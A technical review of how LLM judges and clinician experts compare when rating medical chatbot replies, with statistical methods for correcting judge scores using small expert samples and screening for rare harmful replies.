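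A lack of local knowledge can't fully explain this failure, because the judges did not fail in the same way on a related criterion, understanding of the local context. Perhaps they checked for openly prejudiced wording, while the clinicians noticed advice that assumed a patient had money or transport.

All the judges except GPT-5 were also more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, but they showed no such pattern for missing information. The judges had been instructed to ignore length, yet Gemini's scores rose much more with length than the clinicians' scores for the same answers. Longer answers may have been better, but quality as the clinicians judged it does not fully explain Gemini's odds ratio of 3.38.

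A more specific rubric might have prevented some of these errors. The study contrasts its results with HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which clinicians wrote separate yes/no criteria for each case, such as the drug and dose that a good answer must name. GPT-4.1 reportedly matched physicians there on all 34 criteria examined. These criteria put the clinicians' knowledge into the judge's prompt, but someone has to write them for every case, and they cover only the failures the writer anticipated.

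### Judges that give nearly everything the top score

Mental health replies show the same weakness. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 real questions from an online counselling forum. Each question had four answers, one from a therapist on the forum and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source, and copied out any sentences they found toxic, factually wrong or too close to medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

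Nine LLM judges then did the same task with the same criteria. Most gave higher scores than the professionals did, especially for factual consistency. On toxicity, which covered dismissive and stigmatising language as well as abuse, every judge gave every answer the lowest possible score. Their scores therefore did not reflect the difference between the therapists' answers, which the professionals had rated 2.56 out of 5, and Llama's, which they had rated 1.36. Most judges also found none of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. A few caught some of the medical advice.

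The evidence that the judges ranked the systems wrongly is weaker. Li and colleagues emphasise that every judge rated Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, whereas the professionals rated it below. But the professionals' averages for the two systems were 3.26 and 3.28, so they had almost no preference between them.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) breaks its results down by attribute. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, covers 1,000 conversations, each with one human reply and nine from LLMs. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies on seven attributes. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the four judges. The agreement ICC counts a judge's leniency as error, while the consistency ICC ignores it.

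| Attribute | Consistency ICC | Agreement ICC | Judges' average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
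| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges therefore ranked systems well by how much guidance and information the systems gave. They also ranked them fairly well by empathy but scored all of them too high, which a correction could fix. The judges did much worse on relevance and safety. All the ICCs compare averages for about nine systems, so even the high ones don't show that a judge can pick out a single unhelpful reply.

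Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance may require expertise that the judges lacked. For safety, a simpler explanation is that the systems barely differed, since the experts' averages all lay between 4.46 and 4.96. That can't explain relevance, because the experts gave each system almost the same average for relevance as for understanding, yet o4-mini's consistency was 0.34 for relevance and 0.87 for understanding.

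The published averages suggest a cause that fits both attributes. In seven of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute, the judge's average score was above 4.86 out of 5 and its consistency was never higher than 0.53. In the other 21, consistency was always above 0.68. A judge that gives almost every reply a 5 cannot show that one system is better than another. The perfect scores for demographic bias in Rwanda and the uniform toxicity scores in the counselling study look like the same problem. By checking whether the judge's scores vary, an evaluator can detect this problem before any expert rates a reply.

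### A judge for 6,291 rheumatology answers

Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested an LLM judge on questions from real users. They built ten chatbots for German patients with rheumatic diseases. Each chatbot looked up passages in the guideline for one disease and answered with GPT-4o. Over five months, the chatbots received 6,291 questions. The judge, which ran on the open model gpt-oss:120b, graded every answer on three-point scales, and two rheumatologists independently graded a random sample of 100.

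| What the judge and the rheumatologists graded | Agreement (AC2) with each rheumatologist |
|---|---|
| Safety | 0.91 and 0.96 |
| Patient-centredness | 0.87 and 0.82 |
| Correctness | 0.82 and 0.74 |
| Completeness | 0.81 and 0.68 |
| Readiness to give to a patient | 0.48 and 0.50 |
| Adherence to the guideline | 0.38 (one rheumatologist) |
| Difficulty of the question | 0.15 and 0.19 |

The safety figures are less impressive than they look because the judge gave 95.3% of answers the top safety grade, and AC2, like AC1, can be high when ratings are this lopsided.

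Another reason for caution is that the judge's grades may contradict each other. It graded 6.0% of the answers incorrect, a grade reserved for major errors with potential for harm, but gave less than the top safety grade to only 4.7%. It must therefore have graded at least 75 answers both incorrect and completely safe. Some of these may have been refusals, since the chatbots declined to answer 263 questions. The rest would be contradictions, which could arise because the judge graded each quality in a separate run.

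Only 11 answers received the lowest safety grade. The two rheumatologists reviewed them and agreed that one was potentially unsafe. It said that patients could take cortisone by injection under the skin during a flare. Reviewing 11 answers takes little work, but nobody knows how many of the other 6,280 were unsafe, because the rheumatologists graded only a random sample of 100.

The judge was much stricter than the experts on readiness for patients. It gave the top grade to 21.9% of all answers, while the rheumatologists gave it to 93% and 86% of their sample. Wilhelmi and colleagues connect this with a known tendency of LLM judges to avoid the ends of a scale, but this judge can't do so in general, since it gave the top safety grade almost every time. It may have required plainer language than the rheumatologists did. Patients' opinions support the rheumatologists' grades, since 84.1% of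 the 602 users who completed a survey found the answers easy to understand, although people who struggled with the answers may have been less likely to respond.

Guideline adherence was hard to judge because an answer could be right without following the guideline, or wrong because it followed it. One chatbot answered that no JAK inhibitors, a class of drugs, were specifically approved for a form of spinal arthritis, but one user's comment named two that were. The answer matched the chatbot's guideline, which predated the approvals, so an evaluator who compared the two would have passed it.

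### Errors that judges share

In the Rwandan data, two judges agreed with each other at an average weighted kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.22 for a judge and a clinician. This rough comparison suggests that judges have things in common with one another that they don't share with clinicians.

Suppose that the clinicians' shared standard were the only thing the judges had in common. Treating kappa as a correlation, the agreement between two judges should then be about

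$$\frac{0.22^2}{0.32} \approx 0.15$$

where 0.32 is the agreement between two clinicians. The actual figure is more than three times as high, so the judges shared something that the clinicians did not. It could include sound medical knowledge, and the study itself raises the possibility that LLMs sometimes disagree with clinicians because they are closer to the truth. It also includes the perfect scores for demographic bias and, for most of the judges, leniency about padding.

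The judges came from three developers, so their shared tendency is a different problem from self-preference, in which a judge favours text from its own model family. Self-preference was modest in the same study. The odds of a higher rating for an answer from the judge's own family were 1.66 times as high for Gemini and 1.23 times as high for GPT-5, with no clear effect for GPT-OSS, while MedGemma gave lower ratings to answers from its own family. A hospital can avoid most self-preference by using another developer's model as the judge, but this won't prevent shared errors if most LLMs learned the same mistaken fact, or the same idea of a good answer, from similar text.

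The judges in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better at spotting a dismissive sentence. But even a better model couldn't check an answer against a local prescribing rule that is missing from both its prompt and its training data.

### What a clean sample of 100 replies can rule out

Experts miss rare harm mainly because they read so few replies. If a share $p$ of all replies is harmful, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

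$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An expert who finds no harm in 100 replies can rule out a rate above about 3%, but not a lower rate. For a hospital that sends 5,000 replies a month, 3% would be 150 harmful replies. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 replies with no harm found.

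The rule assumes that the expert recognises every harmful reply in the sample. If experts catch only 70% of the harmful replies they read, the limit after 100 replies in which they find no harm rises to 3/(0.7 × 100), or about 4.3%. Even if experts caught every harmful reply, finding none in a sample of 100 from the rheumatology chatbots would have been compatible with nearly 190 unsafe answers among the 6,291.

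The same arithmetic weakens claims that two sources are equally safe. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 LLM replies with 144 replies by clinicians. Three clinicians rated each reply, giving 432 ratings per group, and each group received three flags for a major safety concern. The effective sample per group is 144, not 432, because each reply was rated three times. Even with no flags, a sample of that size could not have ruled out a harm rate of about 2%.

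Experts can find more failures by writing questions designed to provoke them. Li and colleagues had ten of the counselling study's professionals write 120 such questions, each aimed at a particular mistake. On the questions meant to provoke speculation about medical symptoms, GPT-4 speculated in 82% of its answers and the two Llama models in 83%. These percentages can't be used to estimate how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to cause it. They are also approximate, since GPT-4.1 labelled the answers and a mental health professional who checked 96 of its labels agreed with 72.9% of them.

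### Guessed sources, length and warmth

The diabetes study also recorded whether the raters could tell who had written a reply, whereas most blinded studies just assume they can't. Its 12 cases combined real glucose readings with invented patient descriptions, and each came with 12 questions. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians and an assistant built on GPT-5.1 answered them. The clinicians then rated all the answers except their own, without being told the source.

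The raters guessed the source correctly in 697 of 864 ratings (80.7%), or 87.5% of the time excluding ratings where they were unsure. Removing the names had therefore not hidden the source, and the raters may have preferred the LLM's answers (4.37 out of 5, against 3.58 for the clinicians') partly because of who they thought had written them.

Most raters gave higher median scores to the answers they attributed to the LLM. Guo and colleagues rightly don't treat this as proof of bias. When most of a rater's guesses are correct, the answers attributed to the LLM are mostly its own, and they may simply be better. The 100 wrong guesses would be more informative. If raters scored the LLM's answers lower when they mistook them for a colleague's, the guess probably affected the score. It would also help to know whether the rater whose guesses were right only half the time preferred the LLM's answers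 as strongly as the others did.

The source of an answer doesn't always affect ratings in the same direction, either. In Rwanda, clinicians' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for answers by other clinicians as for answers by LLMs. They may have favoured their colleagues' style, or their colleagues may have known more about working in a Rwandan clinic. The clinicians' preference for their own kind was stronger than that of any LLM judge.

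Length seems to influence experts less than it influences many automated judges. In the diabetes study, the LLM's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, but Guo and colleagues found no significant link between word count and overall quality. Longer clinician answers scored slightly lower for empathy, by about a quarter of a point per 100 words. The two groups overlapped little in length, so the analysis could miss a benefit of longer answers, such as room for a practical next step. In Rwanda, where the range of answers was wider, the clinicians' odds ratio for length was only 1.20.

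It is less clear whether a warm tone hides errors from experts. In the diabetes study, the LLM's largest lead was in empathy (1.06 points), about twice its lead in clinical accuracy (0.56). The warm tone may have raised the accuracy scores, or the answers may have been more accurate as well as warmer. Finding out would require comparing ratings of answers that give the same facts in different tones.

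The accuracy scores themselves were a poor guide to errors. The ICC for a single rater was 0.087 for clinical accuracy, compared with 0.324 for empathy. When one of these specialists marked an answer down for accuracy, another specialist's score for the same answer would usually give little sign of it. (Differences of opinion about good care explain some disagreement among experts, but raters who overlook different errors also disagree.)

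Even so, the clinicians caught problems involving the weight criteria that the UK's National Health Service sets for a group of diabetes drugs, which a judge without the right documents would have missed. Raters explained 23 of their safety flags in writing, and 15 of these comments concerned those criteria, including 13 about the LLM's answers. Both sources received almost the same number of flags, but the comments suggest that the underlying problems differed.

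### Hurried raters

Raters may miss errors in long sessions because they tire or because their strictness gradually drifts, but direct measurements of either effect for LLM output are hard to find. An evaluator can check for both by slipping replies that an expert has already rated back into the queue. For comparison, the Rwandan study ran its judges three times on the full set of answers and found an average kappa of 0.90 between runs, so the judges mostly repeated their scores, including the wrong ones.

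The experts in MentalAlign-70k spent five to ten minutes on each conversation. In that time they read ten replies and gave each one seven scores, which leaves between four and nine seconds per score, including reading. They could hardly have checked each reply for subtle risks at that speed, so the poor agreement between the judges and the experts on safety may be partly the experts' fault.

The professionals in the counselling study spent a median of about four minutes on each answer, including writing explanations. The slower half labelled more sentences as medical advice. The extra time may have helped them notice more, but copying out more sentences also takes longer.

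### Checking every sentence

A more thorough method is to have clinicians compare every sentence with its source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this for medical summaries in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% were hallucinated, meaning that the LLM had made up their content. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%.

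A doctor relies on a whole note, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence adds up. If hallucinations were spread evenly, a note of 30 sentences would have a $1 - 0.9853^{30}$, or 36%, chance of containing at least one. A rater who gives such a note a single score for accuracy may well miss one invented sentence among 29 correct ones. The sentence-by-sentence method makes the rater check every sentence and also look for information in the source that the note leaves out.

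Clinicians did this checking, so the result shows that the way experts are asked to read affects what they find. It is not evidence that software catches what experts miss. This checking is also slow, taking about seven minutes per statement in a similar project on hospital summaries.

An LLM judge with access to the source could make the same comparison for every note. Invented sentences are a more promising target for automation than demographic bias because the judge's prompt contains everything needed to detect them. Testing how many a judge would catch requires annotations like these.

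### Which evaluator catches which failure

The table includes only failures with some evidence behind them, and several rows are each based on one study. "Experts" means people who know the local setting and have time to read the reply.

| Failure | Who is more likely to catch it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | Local experts | Nearly all judges gave every answer a perfect score (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*) |
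| Dismissive or stigmatising language | Experts | Judges gave the lowest toxicity score throughout and missed most flagged sentences (Li and colleagues, counselling study) |
| Breach of a local prescribing rule | Experts who know the rule | 15 of 23 written safety comments concerned one such rule; no judge was tested (Guo and colleagues) |
| Irrelevant padding | Experts | Four of five judges were too lenient (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*) |
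| Too little guidance or information | Judges, when comparing systems | Consistency of 0.85 to 0.95 with experts, on system averages only (Badawi and colleagues) |
| Too many questions at once in an emergency call | Experts, or a simple count of questions | Physicians gave middling ratings, while readability formulas ignore the number of questions (*DispatchMAS*) |
| Answer that follows an outdated guideline | Anyone who knows the current position | A user's comment named approved drugs that the guideline lacked (Wilhelmi and colleagues) |
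| Invented or omitted statement in a summary | Experts who check every sentence; possibly a judge with the source | 1.47% hallucinated and 3.45% omitted, all found by clinicians (Asgari and colleagues) |
| Rare harm among thousands of replies | Neither reliably | A judge flagged 11 of 6,291 answers and experts confirmed one, with the number missed unknown (Wilhelmi and colleagues); a clean expert sample of 100 still allows a rate of 3% |

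## Estimating quality from many automated scores and few expert ratings

An automated judge that misses bad replies can still help a hospital estimate how many of its replies are bad. The judge scores every reply, experts rate a small random sample, and the hospital uses the difference between the two on that sample to correct the judge's average. Because the judge supplements the expert ratings rather than replacing them, the hospital doesn't have to show beforehand that the judge agrees with experts.

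### Correcting the judge's average

Let $f_i$ be the judge's score for reply $i$ and $y_i$ the score an expert would give it. The judge scores all $N$ replies, and experts rate a random sample $S$ of $n$ replies. The corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average score on all the replies, and the second is the average gap between the expert and judge scores on the sample.

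Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 replies. Experts rate 200 of them, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 162 | 4 | 166 |
| Experts reject | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

On the sample, the judge passes 91% and the experts pass 83%, so the judge is 8 points too lenient and the corrected pass rate is

$$0.90 + (0.83 - 0.91) = 0.82$$

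A 95% confidence interval based only on the judge's scores would run from 89.4% to 90.6%. It would be very narrow and about 8 points too high.

The correction works however poor the judge is, because a random sample has the same expected gap as the whole set. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proves this in one line:

$$E[f] + E[y - f] = E[y]$$

The judge's scores cancel out, so the estimate would be right on average even if the judge scored each reply at random, although any single estimate would be less precise.

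The sample has to be random. If the experts had rated only replies that the judge rejected, they would have passed 4 of 18, which is 22 points above the judge's 0% on those replies, and the corrected pass rate would have been 112%. The same version of the judge also has to score every reply. Mozer (2026) warns in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that LLM providers often update their models without notice, so one version may score the sample and another the remaining replies.

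An evaluator could instead try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long replies, without any expert ratings. But length sometimes reflects quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports one test in which the method found a 0.58 share of the two best answers before the length effect was removed and 0.52 after. Correcting with a random sample of expert ratings doesn't require a theory of why the judge is wrong.

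Survey statisticians have used the same formula for decades, for example when a statistical office has cheap records on a whole population and expensive interviews with only a few people. Mozer shows that the corrected average is identical to the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the approach for machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), and it is now known in that field by the paper's title. Their framework also covers quantities such as medians and regression coefficients, and makes no assumptions about the algorithm that supplies the predictions.

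### How much the judge's scores add

If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance of the corrected average is roughly the variance of the gap divided by $n$. In the example, the gap is −1 for 10% of the sample, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. The variance of the gap and of the experts' own ratings are therefore

$$0.12 - 0.08^2 = 0.1136, \qquad 0.83 \times 0.17 = 0.1411$$

The ratio is 1.24, so the 200 expert ratings are worth as much as 248 would be without the judge.

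A weight $\lambda$ on the judge's scores can improve on this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y}_S + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_S\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Here $\bar{y}_S$ and $\bar{f}_S$ are the experts' and the judge's averages on the sample, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the judge's average on all the replies. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original correction, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.67, which gives a pass rate of 82.3%. With the best weight, each expert rating is worth

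$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

ratings, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores. In the example $r$ is about 0.51, so each rating is worth 1.35 and the sample is worth 270.

The margin of error falls modestly, from 5.2 percentage points with the experts alone to 4.7 with the simple correction and 4.5 with the best weight. Doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of about 0.71 between the automated scores and the expert ratings.

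In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians and an LLM judge scored 150 clinical intake notes, and their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric. Taken at face value, those correlations mean that adding the judge's scores makes each physician rating worth 1.8 to 3.9 ratings used without the judge. But the notes came from three models, and pooling systems can inflate a correlation, so a hospital assessing a single system should expect a smaller gain.

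The formula works for any automated metric, including a communication score. A tone score that correlated with clinicians' appropriateness ratings at 0.2 would make 200 ratings as informative as 208. Adding the score would do no harm in a sample of that size, but the experts would still provide nearly all the information.

### The twofold limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass/fail scores and a random sample, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can beat the best-weighted correction. They also proved that this correction's gain can't exceed a factor of two if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the experts pass the system's replies.

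Dorner and colleagues chose this condition to represent a new model that is better at its task than the judge is at judging it. A scorer that approves every reply agrees with the experts as often as they pass a reply, so the limit applies to any judge that agrees with them no more often than that scorer does. The better the system, the more often a judge must agree with experts to escape the limit. If experts pass 98% of replies, a judge that agrees with them 98% of the time is still subject to it.

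Such a judge can nearly double the effective size of the expert sample. Suppose 2% of replies are bad, and the judge rejects all of them along with an equal number of good ones. Each expert rating then provides as much information as 1.96 ratings would without the judge. If the judge wrongly rejected only 0.5% of all replies, it would agree with the experts 99.5% of the time, and each rating would be equivalent to 4.9.

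The twofold limit does not apply to the judge in the worked example, because it agrees with the experts on 88% of the sample, which is more than the 83% they pass. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit of $2/\epsilon$ for a judge that makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the system it judges. Here the judge is wrong on 12% of replies and the system on 17%, so the limit is about 2.8. The higher limit does not guarantee a larger gain, and this judge gains only 1.35.

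A judge is most likely to produce a larger gain when checking a reply is much easier than writing one, as it could be if the judge has a guideline or a patient record that the system lacked. The gain can also be larger if the judge has had specialised training, or if the system is weak and its many failures leave more for the judge to detect.

In tests on general knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, pass/fail judgements more than doubled the effective sample size only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Judges have since improved, but so have the systems they assess, and the limit on the gain depends on the difference between the two. Graded scores helped somewhat. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability instead of a pass/fail judgement, the effective sample size slightly more than doubled for a model only 5% less accurate than itself.

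### How many expert ratings to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this method into a two-stage study design. The judge scores everything, then experts rate a subsample chosen with probabilities that the investigator sets. Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, which stays valid if either the judge's predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Because the investigator knows the probabilities, the estimate is valid even if the judge is poor. With equal probabilities and the judge's score as the prediction, the estimator is the same as the simple correction.

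The investigator starts with a standard power calculation, which gives the number of expert ratings, $n^*$, needed for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The number needed with a judge's help, $n$, then follows from

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{n} - 1\right)(1 - r^2)\right]$$

The table applies this formula to a study that would need 200 expert ratings without a judge, if the judge scores 2,000 replies.

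| Correlation $r$ | $r^2$ | Most that one expert rating can be worth | Expert ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 193 |
| 0.51 | 0.26 | 1.35 | 152 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 106 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10 | 22 |

Scoring more replies with the judge soon helps very little. With $r^2$ at 0.70, even an unlimited number of judge scores would only reduce the number of expert ratings needed from 65 to 60.

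The main practical difficulty is that $r^2$ has to be estimated from a pilot study. If 30 pilot ratings give an $r^2$ of 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.85. At 0.47, the 65 ratings would be worth about 118 ratings instead of the planned 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of $r^2$ or trying a range of values.

Experts can also rate more replies where the judge predicts their scores poorly. If the ratings vary equally across groups, the best sampling rate for each group is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. Kim's example has two groups of 500 items, with an $r^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest design that matches 200 expert ratings uses 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the reduction is small. A badly unbalanced design would take 195,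 with 150 from the group the judge already predicts well and 45 from the other.

Grouping by type of message, such as medication questions and appointment requests, fits the design better than grouping by quality, which Kim suggests. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. But a hospital would rarely want one average that combines empathy and safety, and it needs enough ratings on each quality to report them separately. If messages are grouped by type, the analysis must weight each type by its share of all messages, or the types with extra ratings will count too much.

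### When the sample is very small

The best weight $\lambda$ is itself an estimate from the expert ratings. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that with few ratings, errors in the weight can cost more precision than the judge adds. For normally distributed scores, the weighted correction beats the experts' average alone only if

$$|r| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 2}}$$

An automated score must have a correlation with the expert ratings above 0.07 to improve an estimate from 200 ratings, and above 0.24 to improve one from 20. A tone score with a correlation of 0.2 would therefore make an estimate from 20 ratings slightly worse.

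The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because the same ratings determine both the weight and the estimate. In an experiment on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this source of overconfidence by splitting the ratings in half, estimating the weight on each half and applying it to the other. But this raises the threshold to 0.35 for 20 ratings.

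When failures are rare, even a larger sample may contain no bad replies, and then it can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses them.

### Comparing systems and reusing a correction

Pooling the expert ratings for two systems and applying one correction to both can reverse their ranking. Suppose the automated judge passes 90% of system A's replies and 92% of system B's, while experts would pass 82% and 80%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high for A and 12 points too high for B. A pooled correction of 10 points gives 80% for A and 82% for B, which ranks the worse system first.

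Mozer shows that more expert ratings can't fix this, because the error is the difference between the two systems' gaps. Each system needs its own random sample and correction. With 200 ratings per system and gaps as variable as in the worked example, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.6 points, which is too wide to confirm that A is 2 points better.

Leaving the judge's scores uncorrected is no safer. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* found that differences between medical AI tools were generally more extreme when LLM judges evaluated them than when specialists did.

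Another kind of correction uses the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating prevalence with an imperfect test. If the judge passes a share $\hat p$ of all replies, a share $q_1$ of the good ones and rejects a share $q_0$ of the bad ones, the corrected pass rate is

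$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the worked example, $q_1$ is 162/166 and $q_0$ is 14/34, which gives a pass rate of 80.4%. The margin of error is nearly 10 points, about twice that from the expert ratings alone, because the correction divides by only 0.39, which magnifies every error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, human ratings alone would have been more precise than this correction with any of the judges.

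Unlike subtraction, the older formula can stay accurate when the system's quality changes. Suppose the system gets worse and experts would pass only 60% of its replies. With the same error rates, the judge would pass 82%. Subtracting the old 8 points would give 74%, while the error-rate formula would give the correct 60%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the formula when the rated sample and the new replies contain different shares of good ones.

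However, this correction requires the judge's error rates to stay the same across systems, and they often depend on which system wrote the replies. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The correction's denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In these tests, using a shared correction ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator separately for each system, but that requires expert ratings of each system's replies, so the first comparison saves less expert time than the formula implies.

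### Learning a mix of metrics from expert ratings

Expert ratings can also help improve the metric, which raises $r$. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* reports that 93 physician-scored responses to two cases raised a small judge's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61% on one diagnostic task.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, present a method that learns a weighted mix of metrics. An LLM first writes 17 judge metrics for the task, ranging from single criteria to full rubrics. A search then picks the 30 most relevant metrics from these and a library of 48 published ones, which includes metrics such as BLEU. The software runs all 30 on the rated outputs and puts their scores on a common scale. It then finds the weights $w$ that satisfy

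$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\| = 1} \mathrm{Cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

where $X$ contains the metrics' scores and $y$ the human ratings. This technique, partial least squares, suits data with many overlapping metrics and few ratings. The software keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits them again and drops any LLM-written ones with negative weights.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, none of them medical. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, the mix had the highest correlation with human ratings on all five. Kendall's tau was 0.38 for product descriptions, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary LLM judge. The gap was smaller for simplified sentences, at 0.32 against 0.29. With GPT-4o-mini, the mix failed on travel plans, with a tau of −0.03 against 0.20 for the ordinary judge. The paper's statement that AutoMetrics beats every baseline on all five tasks is therefore true only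 for Qwen.

For a hospital that wants a corrected average, the modest gains would save little expert time. If scores are roughly normal, the taus for simplified sentences correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.48 and 0.45. Each human rating would then be worth as much as 1.29 ratings alone when combined with AutoMetrics, and 1.25 when combined with the ordinary judge.

The method may be more useful for finding out which qualities raters care about. A hospital could include tone and readability scores among the candidates and see whether they receive any weight alongside metrics for content. Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings, but with so few ratings, a metric can receive weight by chance. On the two smallest datasets, with 37 and 57 training examples, adding the published metrics to the LLM-written ones made the mix worse. Ryan and colleagues advise having experts check the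 chosen metrics, and refitting the mix when the underlying LLM changes.

An evaluator shouldn't use the same expert ratings to train a metric and to correct its average without splitting them. The metric will fit the replies it was trained on unusually well, so the gap between its scores and the expert ratings will look smaller than it is on other replies. The evaluator needs either a fresh random sample of expert ratings or a procedure that trains on one part of the ratings and corrects on another.

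### Bad replies and biased experts

A corrected average doesn't show which replies are bad. In the worked example, experts rejected 20 of the 182 sampled replies that the judge had passed. About 1,000 of the 9,000 replies that the judge passed are therefore probably bad, but only the 20 that the experts found have been identified. Deciding which cases an expert should read is a separate problem.

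The correction also can't remove the experts' bias, because it moves the judge's average towards their standard. If they pass replies that omit an urgent warning, the corrected rate counts those replies as good. The two clinicians in the study of missing information had pass rates 18 points apart, so a hospital's corrected pass rate could differ by a similar amount depending on which of them rated the sample. Having that clinician rate more replies would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

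Inconsistency among experts also limits how much the judge can help. A judge can't predict the random part of a rating, so $r^2$ can't exceed the ratings' reliability. The psychiatrists' single-rater ICC for correctness was 0.204, so even with a judge that perfectly captured their shared standard, each rating would be worth about 1.26 ratings used without the judge. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores for each reply would raise this limit to about 1.77, but would triple the cost per reply.

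## Dividing the cases between machine and expert

A hospital that knows roughly how many of its replies are bad still has to find the bad ones. Experts can't read every reply indefinitely, but an automated judge can select replies for them, either those it flags as suspicious or those it scores with low confidence. Experts can also write the criteria that the judge applies, or read everything at first and then less as evidence builds up.

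### Reading what the judge flags

Suppose an LLM system sends 10,000 replies, of which 1% are harmful. An automated judge screens them all with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

If experts recognise every harmful reply they read, they will find 80 among the 1,070 flagged replies, compared with about 11 among 1,070 chosen at random. Screening therefore helps them find more than seven times as many harmful replies for the same number read, even though over nine in ten flags are false alarms.

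The other 20 harmful replies are among the 8,930 that the judge did not flag. The hospital can estimate how many the judge missed by having experts audit a random sample of these replies. In a sample of 500, the experts would find about one harmful reply on average, and about a third of the time they would find none.

Either result leaves the judge's sensitivity uncertain. If the audit finds no harmful replies, the judge could still have missed up to 53 (at 95% confidence), so its sensitivity could be as low as 60%. If the audit finds one, the best estimate is that the judge missed 18, but the 95% interval runs from 1 to about 99, so its sensitivity could be between 45% and 99%.

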